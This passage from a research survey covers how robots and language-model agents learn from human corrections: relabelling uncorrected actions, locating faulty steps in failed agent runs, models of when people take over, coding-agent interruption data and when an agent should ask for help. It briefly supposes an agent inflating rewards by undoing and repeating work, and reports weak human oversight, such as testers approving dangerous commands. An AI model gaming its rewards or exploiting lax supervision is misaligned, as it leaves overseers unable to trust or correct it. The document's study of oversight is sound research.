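Other methods go further and imitate the uncorrected steps. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) tests whether this helps. It compares several methods that share a base policy and differ only in how they use the robot's own actions. The table shows average success over five simulated tasks in two settings, one where each learner collected its own data and one where all learners trained on the same data.

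| Use of the robot's uncorrected actions | Own data | Shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Imitate all of them (intervention-weighted regression) | 70.0% | 79.7% |
| Imitate all except those just before a takeover (Sirius) | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Imitate those from successful runs (CEILing) | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| Replace them with better actions (SeRA) | 94.7% | 97.0% |

Copying the robot's uncorrected actions was worse on average than discarding them, even when the method first removed the steps before each takeover. Success fell most when the task was to push a T-shaped block into place. With shared data, it dropped from 86.5% to 52.1% on that task when the robot imitated everything.

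This result is stronger than it may seem, because the simulated teacher acted perfectly and took over whenever the robot's action differed too much from its own. While the teacher was watching, its silence meant the robot's action was close to the best one. But the teacher checked less often as training went on, so some of the silence meant only that it wasn't watching, which is common with real people too.

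The experiment therefore counts against treating silence as a reason to copy an action, but not necessarily against Spencer and colleagues' weaker reading, because an action can be acceptable and still be a poor example. Spencer and colleagues' method did poorly in Cai and colleagues' driving test, completing only 1% of drives after 10,000 steps, though that is one result in one simulator.

SeRA, the method that did best, keeps the situations from earlier runs but replaces the robot's actions. Later versions of the policy have learned from more corrections, so they may know better what to do there. The procedure is as follows:

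1. Show each old camera image or other observation to the later versions of the policy, and record what they would do.
2. Keep the newest version's answer only if at least ten later versions are available and they roughly agree.
3. Draw a region around that answer, with a radius equal to its distance from the robot's old action.
4. Train the policy to choose actions inside the region.

Different versions of a policy can share the same error, so SeRA accepts a region of actions rather than one exact action. On a three-piece assembly task, removing the check for agreement cut success from 98.9% to 9.5%, and using the new answers as almost exact targets cut it to 36.3%.

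Relabelling explains only part of SeRA's lead. Its policy plans 16 actions at a time, and a takeover often begins or ends partway through a group. The basic method discards these groups, while SeRA keeps the human actions in them. That change alone raised the averages to 91.5% and 94.8%, and relabelling added another two or three points. The differences were larger on a real tomato-picking robot, where the basic method succeeded in 8 of 20 trials, the version with partial groups in 12, and full SeRA in 16.

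As with the language-model agents described earlier, a learner's own steps are safer to imitate once a teacher has approved each one.

### Finding the step that made an agent fail

It can be hard for a person correcting an agent to say which step was wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to find the faulty steps in 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The experts spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and discussed these cases until they agreed.

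The resulting benchmark, Who&When, labels the decisive error in each failed run. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and then continuing correctly, would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several such mistakes, the earliest one counts. Almost any early point in a run can lead to success if every later action is correct, so the experts must judge which actions were mistakes before the definition can identify the faulty step.

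Experts often disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled every step of 289 runs, and they disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another would have accepted an attempt to write code. There may therefore be no single correct answer, and the paper proposes ranking steps by how many experts blame them.

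The best language model method in 2025 named the right agent in 53.5% of Who&When cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Results have since improved a lot. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on the same runs. The table shows the results with GLM-5.2, one of the models used. "All at once" means the model reads the whole run and names a step.

| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
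|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Best earlier method | 43.5% | 51.6% | 69.0% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

For the best earlier method, each column gives the highest score any earlier method achieved. A simple prompt already finds the right part of the run about two thirds of the time, so most of the progress has been in identifying the exact step. The exact step matters for training because blaming the neighbouring one may penalize a good action.

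DeFA first maps which steps used information or instructions from earlier ones, then follows those links from suspicious steps to their causes and effects. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. It retrieved the right table at step 12, misread it at step 16 by leaving out *Demon Slayer*, and gave the wrong total at step 19. DeFA correctly traced the error to step 16. A discounted penalty, which is larger for steps closer to the end, would have penalized step 19 the most and, if the discount was close to 1, step 12 almost as much as step 16.

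On 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of cases, and even the simple prompt found it in 69.7%. Who&When Pro contains deliberately inserted errors, so the right answer is known in advance and may be easier to spot. Natural failures are probably closer to those in the original benchmark, where some answers marked wrong may be steps that another expert would have chosen.

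Because step labels are costly and often ambiguous, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes a way to locate errors without them.

### What step-level feedback adds to the outcome

When the faulty step is hard to find, a developer might reward only the final result and rely on many runs to reveal which steps tend to cause failure. This produces better agents, but not mainly by improving each step. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after such training. They put both versions in the same situations in two tasks where they could measure the quality of a single action. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, they calculated each action's exact value. In a coding task, they ran tests on the code after each turn.

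| Task | Trained model's action was better, all situations | Trained model's action was better, just after an error |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 42.8% | 65.7% |
| Coding | 46.8% | 67.3% |

Training on outcomes mostly taught the model to recover from errors. When continuing from the same errors, the trained model succeeded more often than the original, by 51.3% to 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% to 22.9% in coding. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.33 while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.10.

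Outcome rewards give an agent little reason to avoid an error that it can usually fix later. This is fine for many tasks, but an agent that makes mistakes and then repairs them needs extra turns, and is dangerous where a mistake can't be undone.

Accurate feedback on each step reduced the problem. When Zhu and colleagues added the exact value of each action to the reward in FrozenLake, the agent did better with few turns available. GiGPO also helped there. It estimates the quality of a step by finding places where several runs received the same observation, then comparing the rewards that followed different actions. But on BFCL, a test of tool use where no exact step values exist, GiGPO did no better than training on outcomes alone. Identical observations may be rarer in such tasks, and the histories behind them may differ.

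An agent can also judge its own steps once it knows how the run ended. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, the agent reviews each finished run and estimates how much of the task it had completed before each action. If pₜ is the estimate at step t, that step earns an extra reward of

β(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)

In the worked case, suppose the estimate rose from 10% to 20% at step 2 and fell from 40% to 25% at step 5. The harmless step would receive an extra reward of 0.10β and the mistake a penalty of 0.15β. The extra rewards add up to β(p_T − p₁), which depends only on the first and last estimates, so an agent can't increase the total by undoing and repeating its work.

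On WebShop, this raised the success rate by 9.0, 11.6 and 5.8 points over baseline training for models of three sizes.

Knowing the outcome seems to matter. When the researchers asked two models to estimate their progress during a task without examples, success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. When the models first saw examples annotated after the outcome was known, success rose to 59.6% and 47.3% respectively. In one failed case, an agent treated a colour as already selected when it was only available to choose.

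Identifying the steps to blame can also be useful without changing the model's weights. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for later ones. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with Trace2Skill's usual analysis.

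## When people step in

RLIF penalizes the step just before a takeover, which works best if the person reacts at once. Other methods make different assumptions about timing, and most researchers also build such an assumption into their tests. Supervising a robot for hours is slow and expensive, so they usually develop their methods with simulated teachers that take over according to a formula. If the formula describes people badly, a method that does well in simulation may fail with real people.

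### Formulas for timing

The simplest model is the one Luo and colleagues used in most of their RLIF experiments, a threshold on how much worse the robot's current action is than the teacher's own. Let Q(s, a) be the value she puts on action a in state s, π the robot's policy and π_h hers. Then

P(takeover) = β if Q(s, π_h(s)) > Q(s, π(s)) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

with β at about 0.95. A small δ describes a teacher who steps in over minor faults. The 1 − β stands for takeovers without a good reason, and at 5% per step these would interrupt almost every 100-step run, even by a perfect robot. Luo and colleagues warn that the model may not represent real people well.

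In their tests, timing sometimes mattered a lot. When a simulated hand had to turn a pen, RLIF scored 88 with a skilled teacher who followed this formula, but only 43 when the same teacher took over at random. On Walker2d, random timing did little harm with a skilled teacher, though it had ruined the results with a poor one.

The threshold leaves out what the person can know. A robot acts too fast for anyone to inspect each action beforehand, so she has to rely on what she expects it to do. Taking over also costs effort. MILE, the method by Korkmaz and Bıyık, includes both:

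P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − Q̄(s) − c)

Here a_h is the action the person would take, Q̄(s) is the average value of the actions she expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. With c = 1, she takes over 16% of the time if the value of her action equals Q̄(s), 50% if it is 1 higher, and 98% if it is 3 higher. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a collision would do more damage.

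The formula also lets a robot learn without a reward. MILE assumes that the person picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). For any two actions, the difference in value then equals the difference in log probability:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = log π_h(a | s) − log π_h(a′ | s)

The learner can therefore replace the unknown values with its policy's log probabilities and train that policy to predict both when the person takes over and what she does. A second network learns what she expects of the robot. When she doesn't intervene, training narrows the gap between the policy's choice and the action she expected, which is more cautious than training the policy to copy every uncorrected step.

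On a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80% success after 12 supervised runs, while methods that imitated the takeovers improved little. MILE also matched or beat every other method tested in simulation, but there the simulated teacher followed MILE's own formula for when to step in. In a better test of the formula, ten people supervised the real arm, and the formula predicted their takeovers more accurately than either a trained classifier or always predicting that nobody would step in.

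Both formulas consider only the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may watch for longer than that, for example by letting a robot fail in a way it can recover from before they take control. Teegavarapu and colleagues, who developed Q-OIL, therefore proposed a formula based on recent progress:

P(takeover) = p₁ if V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and p₂ otherwise

V(s) is the expected reward from state s under the best possible policy, k is the number of steps the person looks back, and p₁ is larger than p₂.

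Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for picking up a pen, with a discount of 0.95 per step, and its gripper is 20 steps away. The state is worth 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. Eight useful steps would raise the value to 0.54, but if the gripper hovers instead, the value stays at 0.36. Each hovering action wastes only one step, so it is worth about 0.02 less than moving toward the pen. A teacher who follows Luo and colleagues' formula with δ = 0.05 therefore has no reason to step in, however long the hovering lasts. With the same δ and k = 8, the progress formula gives the higher probability of a takeover because the value has not risen.

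### Takeovers during robot training

To see which description fits people better, Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight participants who already knew how to control a robot remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. Participants watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The researchers also trained a strong policy for each task and used its value estimates to score every action the robot or the person took.

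The quality of the robot's current action, relative to the best one available, was almost the same whether or not people took over. Recent progress differed much more between the two cases. People tended to take over after the estimated value had levelled off or fallen, and this was true of every participant and every task.

This result may be biased. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or "making insufficient progress". If the instructions to participants used similar words, they may have encouraged the pattern the study found.

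The progress formula was also the best of three at predicting takeovers in data held back for testing, but it was not very accurate.

| Timing model | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Bad current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Lack of recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

When the progress formula predicted a takeover, it was wrong more than four times out of five. The figures imply that it flagged about 29% of all steps to catch 61% of the takeovers. Stalled progress therefore explains some of the timing of takeovers, but not most of it. The comparison also left out MILE's formula, so nobody has shown that progress predicts takeovers better than an account that includes effort and expectations.

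### The quality of takeovers

The same study measured how good people's corrective actions were. If an action leaves n steps to the goal and the best action would leave n\*, its score is n/n\*, so 1 is perfect and higher is worse. Actions during takeovers averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations. In 83% of takeovers, the person made slower progress than the expert policy would have, and in 30% the robot ended further from the goal than it started. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

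These scores may make people look worse than they were. A wasted step raises the ratio more when the goal is near, and the value estimates came from one trained policy, so they may be too low for sound approaches that the policy seldom used. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and the final policies often preferred different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. Even so, 30% is a large share of takeovers to end in a worse position, and a good reason not to treat every corrective action as an example to copy.

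### Choosing between simulated teachers

A formula can predict individual takeovers poorly and still be useful for comparing learning methods. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six algorithms on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs, and ranked the algorithms by their final success rates. When they repeated the comparison with simulated teachers, the teacher that responded to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the people.

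A researcher using the other simulated teachers would have reached different conclusions. A teacher that responded to bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, and one that took over at random favoured HIL, which adds people's actions to the data for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Six algorithms can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But six is a small number, and three of them were closely related: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without imitation, and the version with no bonus for human steps. Each algorithm also had few runs, so repeating the human experiment might produce a slightly different order.

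### Correcting an arm in motion

Wang and colleagues studied timing in a very different setting, in the block-placing experiment mentioned earlier. Each of the 120 participants supervised 64 placements and corrected the robot arm by pushing it. The researchers had deliberately given the robot some targets that were slightly off or belonged to another colour. They told participants that the robot was learning from them and that successful placements would earn a bonus. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the full bonus.

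The researchers trained a network to predict whether and when the first push would come. It used seven features of the arm's motion, including how efficient the path was, how directly the arm moved towards the goal, how steady its direction was and how clearly its motion showed where it was going. A second network used only efficiency, the usual assumption in earlier work. The network with all seven features predicted pushes better, especially when the data included late ones.

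No single feature explained when people stepped in. Leaving out efficiency made predictions worse once the data included pushes from the last 30% of the movement. Directness mattered most when the data ran up to 80% or 90% of the movement, and steadiness mattered only when the data covered all of it.

Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions, which seems to conflict with the Q-OIL study. But distance at one moment doesn't measure progress over time, and an arm on a planned path seldom gets stuck, so participants had little stalling to react to. A slightly wrong target may also be hard to see until the arm has almost reached it, which could explain why so many pushes came late.

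Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to the history of a movement and not just to its current state. This agrees with Teegavarapu and colleagues, but Wang's experiment is weaker evidence because both networks received the history as input. Comparing the networks therefore shows the benefit of more features, not of a longer memory.

### Timing as a clue to the goal

The moment of a correction can also help a robot work out what the person wants. If someone stops an arm that is moving smoothly towards the red hole, red is probably not the goal, since few people would step in at that point if it were. Let ξ be the planned path, t the time of the push and g a possible goal. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

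P(g | t, ξ) ∝ P(t | g, ξ)

and the network that predicts pushes supplies the right-hand side. The robot can also use the place where the person takes hold of the arm and the direction in which she first moves it. Another network predicts from these where she will let go, and so which goal she has in mind. Wang and colleagues combined the two clues, with more weight on timing:

P(g | t, push, ξ) ∝ P(t | g, ξ)^0.8 · P(push | g)^0.2

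For corrections in the first 90% of the movement, the combination estimated the goal more accurately than either clue alone, so a robot could start helping before the person finished correcting it. When the data included the last 10%, the combination was less accurate than the push alone. By then, people often took hold of the arm close to the goal, so their hand position already indicated where it was.

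Knowing when people pushed the arm did not help the researchers infer the small region where the gripper must release a block for it to drop into its hole. They were already using the place where people let go of the arm, which was usually very near the goal, so timing could add little. Timing is also a poor guide to exact position, because a person would probably push at about the same moment whether the right spot was at the centre of the hole or a centimetre to the left. Wang and colleagues suggest that timing might still help with precise requirements in harder tasks, where the end of a correction is less informative.

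### Interruptions and pushback in coding sessions

A coding agent works in turns. Each turn starts with a message from the user, ends with the agent's reply, and may contain dozens of actions in between. An interruption stops the agent during a turn, so the user chooses when it happens. Pushback is a message after the turn that corrects the work, rejects it, or reports that it failed. Its timing depends mainly on when the agent finishes.

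In the September 2026 version of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%. Part of the gap is probably because short turns leave users little time to notice a problem and react. Half the turns lasted no more than about 20 seconds, and nine in ten ended within 90 seconds. Timing formulas for robots, which a person watches continuously, therefore apply to only a small share of the corrections of coding agents.

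Many interruptions came at a natural pause. Presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of all agent actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Users often redirected the agent at that point, before it had changed any code. In the database example, the user would stop the agent when it proposed the migration at step 9, before it ran the scripts.

The interruption percentage is more reliable than the pushback percentage. Interruptions appear directly in the logs, but identifying pushback takes judgment, and a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, did it. On 100 messages that people had already labelled, the model correctly distinguished pushback from other messages 79% of the time. Two human annotators had agreed on 94%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but the true pushback rate could still be well above or below 45.7%. The model was also instructed to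 count a change of mind as a correction, so some of what it labelled pushback followed work that had matched the original request.

The sample is also limited to developers who chose to install a logging tool and publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own project. The dataset excludes sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, so some of the worst failures are missing.

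### Experience and attention

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study shows how supervision changes as people get used to an agent. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

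Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so she has less need to interrupt. But people who reach 750 sessions also chose to keep using the tool, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

People are also less involved in complex tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks involved a human in some way, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. People seem to check a smaller share of steps in the tasks where an early mistake has the most time to spread, probably because there are too many steps to check.

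The approval figures predate a change to the product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its plans have by default used an automated check instead of the user's approval since August. An action taken without the user's approval is now weaker evidence of how much the user trusts the agent.

Even an explicit approval may be weak evidence that a user endorses an action. Users approved 97% of the individual actions that Claude Code asked about, but rejected 39% of its plans. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work and were each asked once to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason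 to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the results to argue for its automated check. Still, a model trained to treat those approvals as endorsements would learn that dangerous commands were welcome.

### Which mistakes people correct

A mistake leads to a correction only if someone is watching, notices it and thinks it worth correcting. Suppose a developer watches an agent half the time. While watching, she notices 80% of misplaced buttons on a web page and corrects three quarters of those, so 30% of all such mistakes lead to a correction. She notices only 4% of security flaws while watching and corrects every one she notices, so 2% of all security flaws lead to a correction. If the agent makes 100 mistakes of each kind, the learner receives 30 corrections about buttons and two about security. Judging by the corrections alone, buttons would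 seem to be 15 times as big a problem, and the developer would seem to have accepted 98 insecure pieces of code.

SWE-chat contains signs of such a bias. User interface design was one of the two kinds of work with the most pushback, and users pushed back after 74% of messages there. Interface faults are easy to see, although agents may also be worse at this work. An automated scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line in code written almost entirely by agents as in code that developers and agents wrote together, yet users pushed back at nearly the same rate in both cases. One scanner rule accounted for a third of the flaws, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

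Patience also affects which states the corrections cover. People who wait for a robot to stall provide corrections that start well after the trouble began, and few from when it started. People differ in how long they wait, too. In MILE's formula, the chance of a takeover depends only on the advantage of stepping in minus the effort c. A satisfied person and one who finds the controls a nuisance can therefore behave identically, so Korkmaz and Bıyık have to set c by hand. If c is set too low, the robot will treat a person's reluctance to take over as approval of what it is doing.

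People may also step in for reasons unrelated to a mistake. In Anthropic's February study, besides the users who already had enough help, 7% of interruptions came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. A coding agent trained as in RLIF, with a penalty before every interruption, would lose reward in all of these cases for work that may have been fine.

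Trust is harder to account for because it can make people step in either more or less. MILE implies that a person who expects good actions from a robot will take over less. But in an earlier analysis of their block-placing experiment, Wang and colleagues found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot appeared more competent. Experienced Claude Code users likewise gave the agent more freedom and interrupted it more.

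Corrections may become less frequent because the agent has improved or because people have stopped looking. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Improvement is the likelier explanation in this case, because the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks, which was measured separately, doubled over the same months.

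## When the agent should ask for a correction

When people have stopped watching an agent, it can still get corrections by asking for them. In machine-gated correction, the system decides when to pause and involve the teacher, who can do other work until then. The difficulty is deciding which steps justify an interruption.

### The cost of a question

Let p be the probability that the agent is about to make a mistake, L the cost if someone finds the mistake later, and c the cost of interrupting the person now. The agent should ask when

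p × L > c

Suppose a coding agent has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong approach, and finding out only at the end would waste 30 minutes of work. Carrying on without asking wastes 1.5 minutes on average, so a question that takes one minute is worth asking. The break-even probability is the time the question takes divided by the time a wrong approach would waste, which is about 3% here.

A developer might need only one minute to read and answer the question, but another ten to get back into what she was doing. At 11 minutes per question, the agent should no longer ask. But if the mistake would be irreversible, such as a migration that destroys a week of data, the agent should ask even when an error is much less likely.

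| Situation | Cost of asking | Cost of the mistake | Ask if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer, reversible mistake | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 3.3% |
| Slow return to other work, reversible mistake | 11 minutes | 30 minutes | 37% |
| Slow return to other work, irreversible mistake | 11 minutes | 40 hours | 0.5% |

The rule assumes that the answer will prevent the mistake. In Anthropic's approval experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. If the person catches mistakes at that rate, the one-minute question saves 12 seconds on average. People may also lack the information to answer well. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) argues that someone asked to approve a single step often can't see its later consequences, such as the trouble a tight flight connection can cause for the rest of a trip.

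*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures a question's usefulness by how much the answer raises the probability the agent assigns to the user's true goal. "Do you want existing rows changed too?" might raise it from 40% to 95%, while "Shall I continue?" might barely change it. This calculation requires the true goal, which developers know for training tasks but a deployed agent does not.

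### How the value of an answer declines

A mistake usually does more harm the longer the agent builds on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 84 tasks that were each missing a piece of information. A simulated user supplied it at a fixed point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. The table covers two kinds of missing information, the goal (what to produce) and the input (which data to use). MCP-Atlas tests agents on short tasks with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests them on repairs to real code. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

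| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the task | After 50% | After 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the short tool tasks, learning the goal halfway through was almost useless. In the coding tasks, even a very late answer was much better than none, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. Late answers also wasted more work. In the coding tasks, the average number of useless actions before the answer rose from 0.7 to 10.4 as the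 delay grew.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask questions, in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through a session for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude, which is late for a question about the goal. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions (3% compared with 11%), though the models differ in other ways too. All three are about a year old, and newer models may ask at better times.

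### Disagreement and the chance of success

A system needs an estimate of p to apply the cost rule, and most methods for estimating it come from robotics. EnsembleDAgger (2019) trains several policies on different random samples of the teacher's data and asks for help when their actions disagree. The policies tend to agree in familiar states, because they learned from similar examples, and to disagree in new ones.

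But a familiar state can still be difficult. When a robot has to place a ring over a peg, every demonstration includes the moment just before the ring goes on, so the policies may agree there even though a tiny error will jam the ring. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore added a second signal, the estimated chance of success:

1. The robot measures novelty, the variance of the actions that its policies propose.
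2. Another network estimates the probability of reaching the goal from the current state, with a discount for delay. Risk is 1 minus this estimate.
3. The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.

Developers set a budget, such as asking at 1% of steps, and the algorithm chooses thresholds that about 1% of past states exceed. This is easier than estimating how bad each mistake would be, but the robot then asks about as often when a mistake would waste a minute as when it would break the arm.

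On the ring task in simulation, the trained robot succeeded by itself in 73 of 100 trials. With either of the two signals alone, it succeeded in 49.

### Handing control back

A robot also has to decide when to take control back from the teacher. Suppose it asks for help when the predicted difference between its action and the teacher's rises above 0.5, and takes control back when the difference falls below 0.5. If the readings are 0.55, 0.48, 0.52, 0.45, 0.51, 0.3 and 0.15, control changes hands six times. If the robot instead waits until the difference falls below 0.2 to take control back, control changes hands only twice.

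Each switch of control between the agent and the person takes time, because the person has to stop other work and understand the situation. Suppose a switch takes as long as k actions, and each takeover involves two switches, one at the start and one at the end. Ten takeovers of two actions each then take as long as 20k + 20 actions, while two takeovers of ten actions each take as long as 4k + 20. When k is 5, the totals are 120 and 40.

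*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduced separate thresholds for this reason. The method predicts the difference to decide when to ask, but measures it directly during a takeover, when the person's actions are available for comparison. In three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often on average than SafeDAgger, an earlier method with a single threshold. With a real robot smoothing and folding cloth, LazyDAgger succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with 21 switches in total, while SafeDAgger succeeded in 2 of 10 with 53 switches. SafeDAgger often ended takeovers before the person had got the robot past the difficult part.

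### Uncertainty that responds to feedback

Policies in an ensemble can agree on an action that the teacher no longer wants, because they all learned from the same old demonstrations. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, address this with ConformalDAgger, which updates the robot's uncertainty during a task. The robot puts an interval of width q on either side of its planned action and adjusts q so that the interval contains the teacher's action a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Whenever the teacher acts, the update is

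q ← q + (γ / p_obs)(err − α)

Here err is 1 if the teacher's action falls outside the interval and 0 if it falls inside, α is the target error rate of 0.1, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. Dividing by p_obs, the probability of getting feedback at that step, gives more weight to rare feedback. An action outside the interval widens it nine times as much as an action inside narrows it, so the width settles when about one action in ten falls outside. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide.

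In a simulated task, the researchers changed where the teacher wanted a cup placed. The teacher's share of the steps immediately rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with an ensemble, and ConformalDAgger's robot learned the new goal faster. When the goal stayed the same, the two methods performed similarly. A real robot that used ConformalDAgger and had learned to wipe a whiteboard in straight lines also asked for corrections more often after the person switched to a zigzag.

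The 90% guarantee holds only as a long-run average, so it may fail on a short task. The interval also can't adjust without feedback. In these experiments, the robot received feedback on about a fifth of steps even when it did not ask, so the interval could still adjust when the robot was wrongly confident.

### Learning when the teacher would step in

Uncertainty is only an indirect sign that a teacher would object. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a driving simulation in which the car ahead turned suddenly. The teacher would have stepped in, but uncertainty, measured by disagreement within an ensemble, stayed too low to trigger a request. Later, the same measure triggered a request on a bend that the learner could already handle.

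Their method, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), learns to predict the teacher's objections:

1. The teacher watches the first two runs continuously and takes over when necessary.
2. For each state in which the teacher acted, a network learns to give the teacher's action a score of −1. It learns to give the robot's current action a score of +1 if the two differ by more than a set amount.
3. Further training carries high scores back to earlier states, so the robot can ask before it reaches the trouble.
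4. The robot asks when its planned action scores higher than 95% of its actions in past states. It hands back control, or rather resumes it, when its action and the teacher's are close again.

The score for a given state falls as the robot's behaviour there comes to match the teacher's. Disagreement within an ensemble has no such direct link to the teacher's behaviour.

With 2,000 steps of help from the teacher, the AIM car completed 82% of its test drives, almost as many as the teacher (84%). EnsembleDAgger reached 60% and ThriftyDAgger 58%. Without the third step, AIM's success rate fell to 57%. The teacher was a trained network, so these tests do not show how well AIM can predict a real person's objections.

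### CowCorpus and the users of web agents

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict real interventions. They recorded 20 people using CowPilot, a browser extension in which an agent based on GPT-4o highlights each action before taking it. Users could pause the agent at any time, take over and hand back control. Each person completed ten set tasks, such as finding flights from Phoenix to Miami within a budget, and ten of their own choice. Their dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 trajectories with over 4,200 actions by people and the agent.

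People often stepped in because the agent had chosen the wrong button or was stuck in a loop. Sometimes they had left out a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and noticed only when they saw what the agent was doing. They also took over on pages the agent couldn't operate, for example to solve a captcha.

The researchers grouped the users by how often they intervened, how many steps they took, when they acted and whether they gave control back.

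| Style | Interventions | Timing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost none | – | – |
| Takeover | Few | Late | Usually keeps control |
| Hands-on | Frequent, with many steps | Fairly late | Sometimes hands back control |
| Collaborative | Selective and short | Earlier | Usually hands back control |

The researchers chose the number of groups, and 20 people are too few to establish that these are general types. But the differences matter when an agent is deciding whether to ask a question, because a collaborative user may welcome one that a hands-off user would find annoying.

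Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict interventions. At each step, the model received the history, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and output either a request for user input or a signal to continue. The researchers left out hands-off users, who never intervened. The test data contained 251 steps, and users intervened at 37 of them.

| Predictor | Correct decisions | Interventions predicted | Questions at the right step |
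|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85.3% | 0% | – |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 100% | 14.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 32.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 43.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 85.3% | 21.6% | 50.0% |

Training raised Gemma's share of correct decisions about whether to ask by 61.4 percentage points, but the untrained model had asked at almost nine steps in ten. The trained model was correct no more often than a rule of never asking. It was more useful than that rule because half of its questions came at the right step, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

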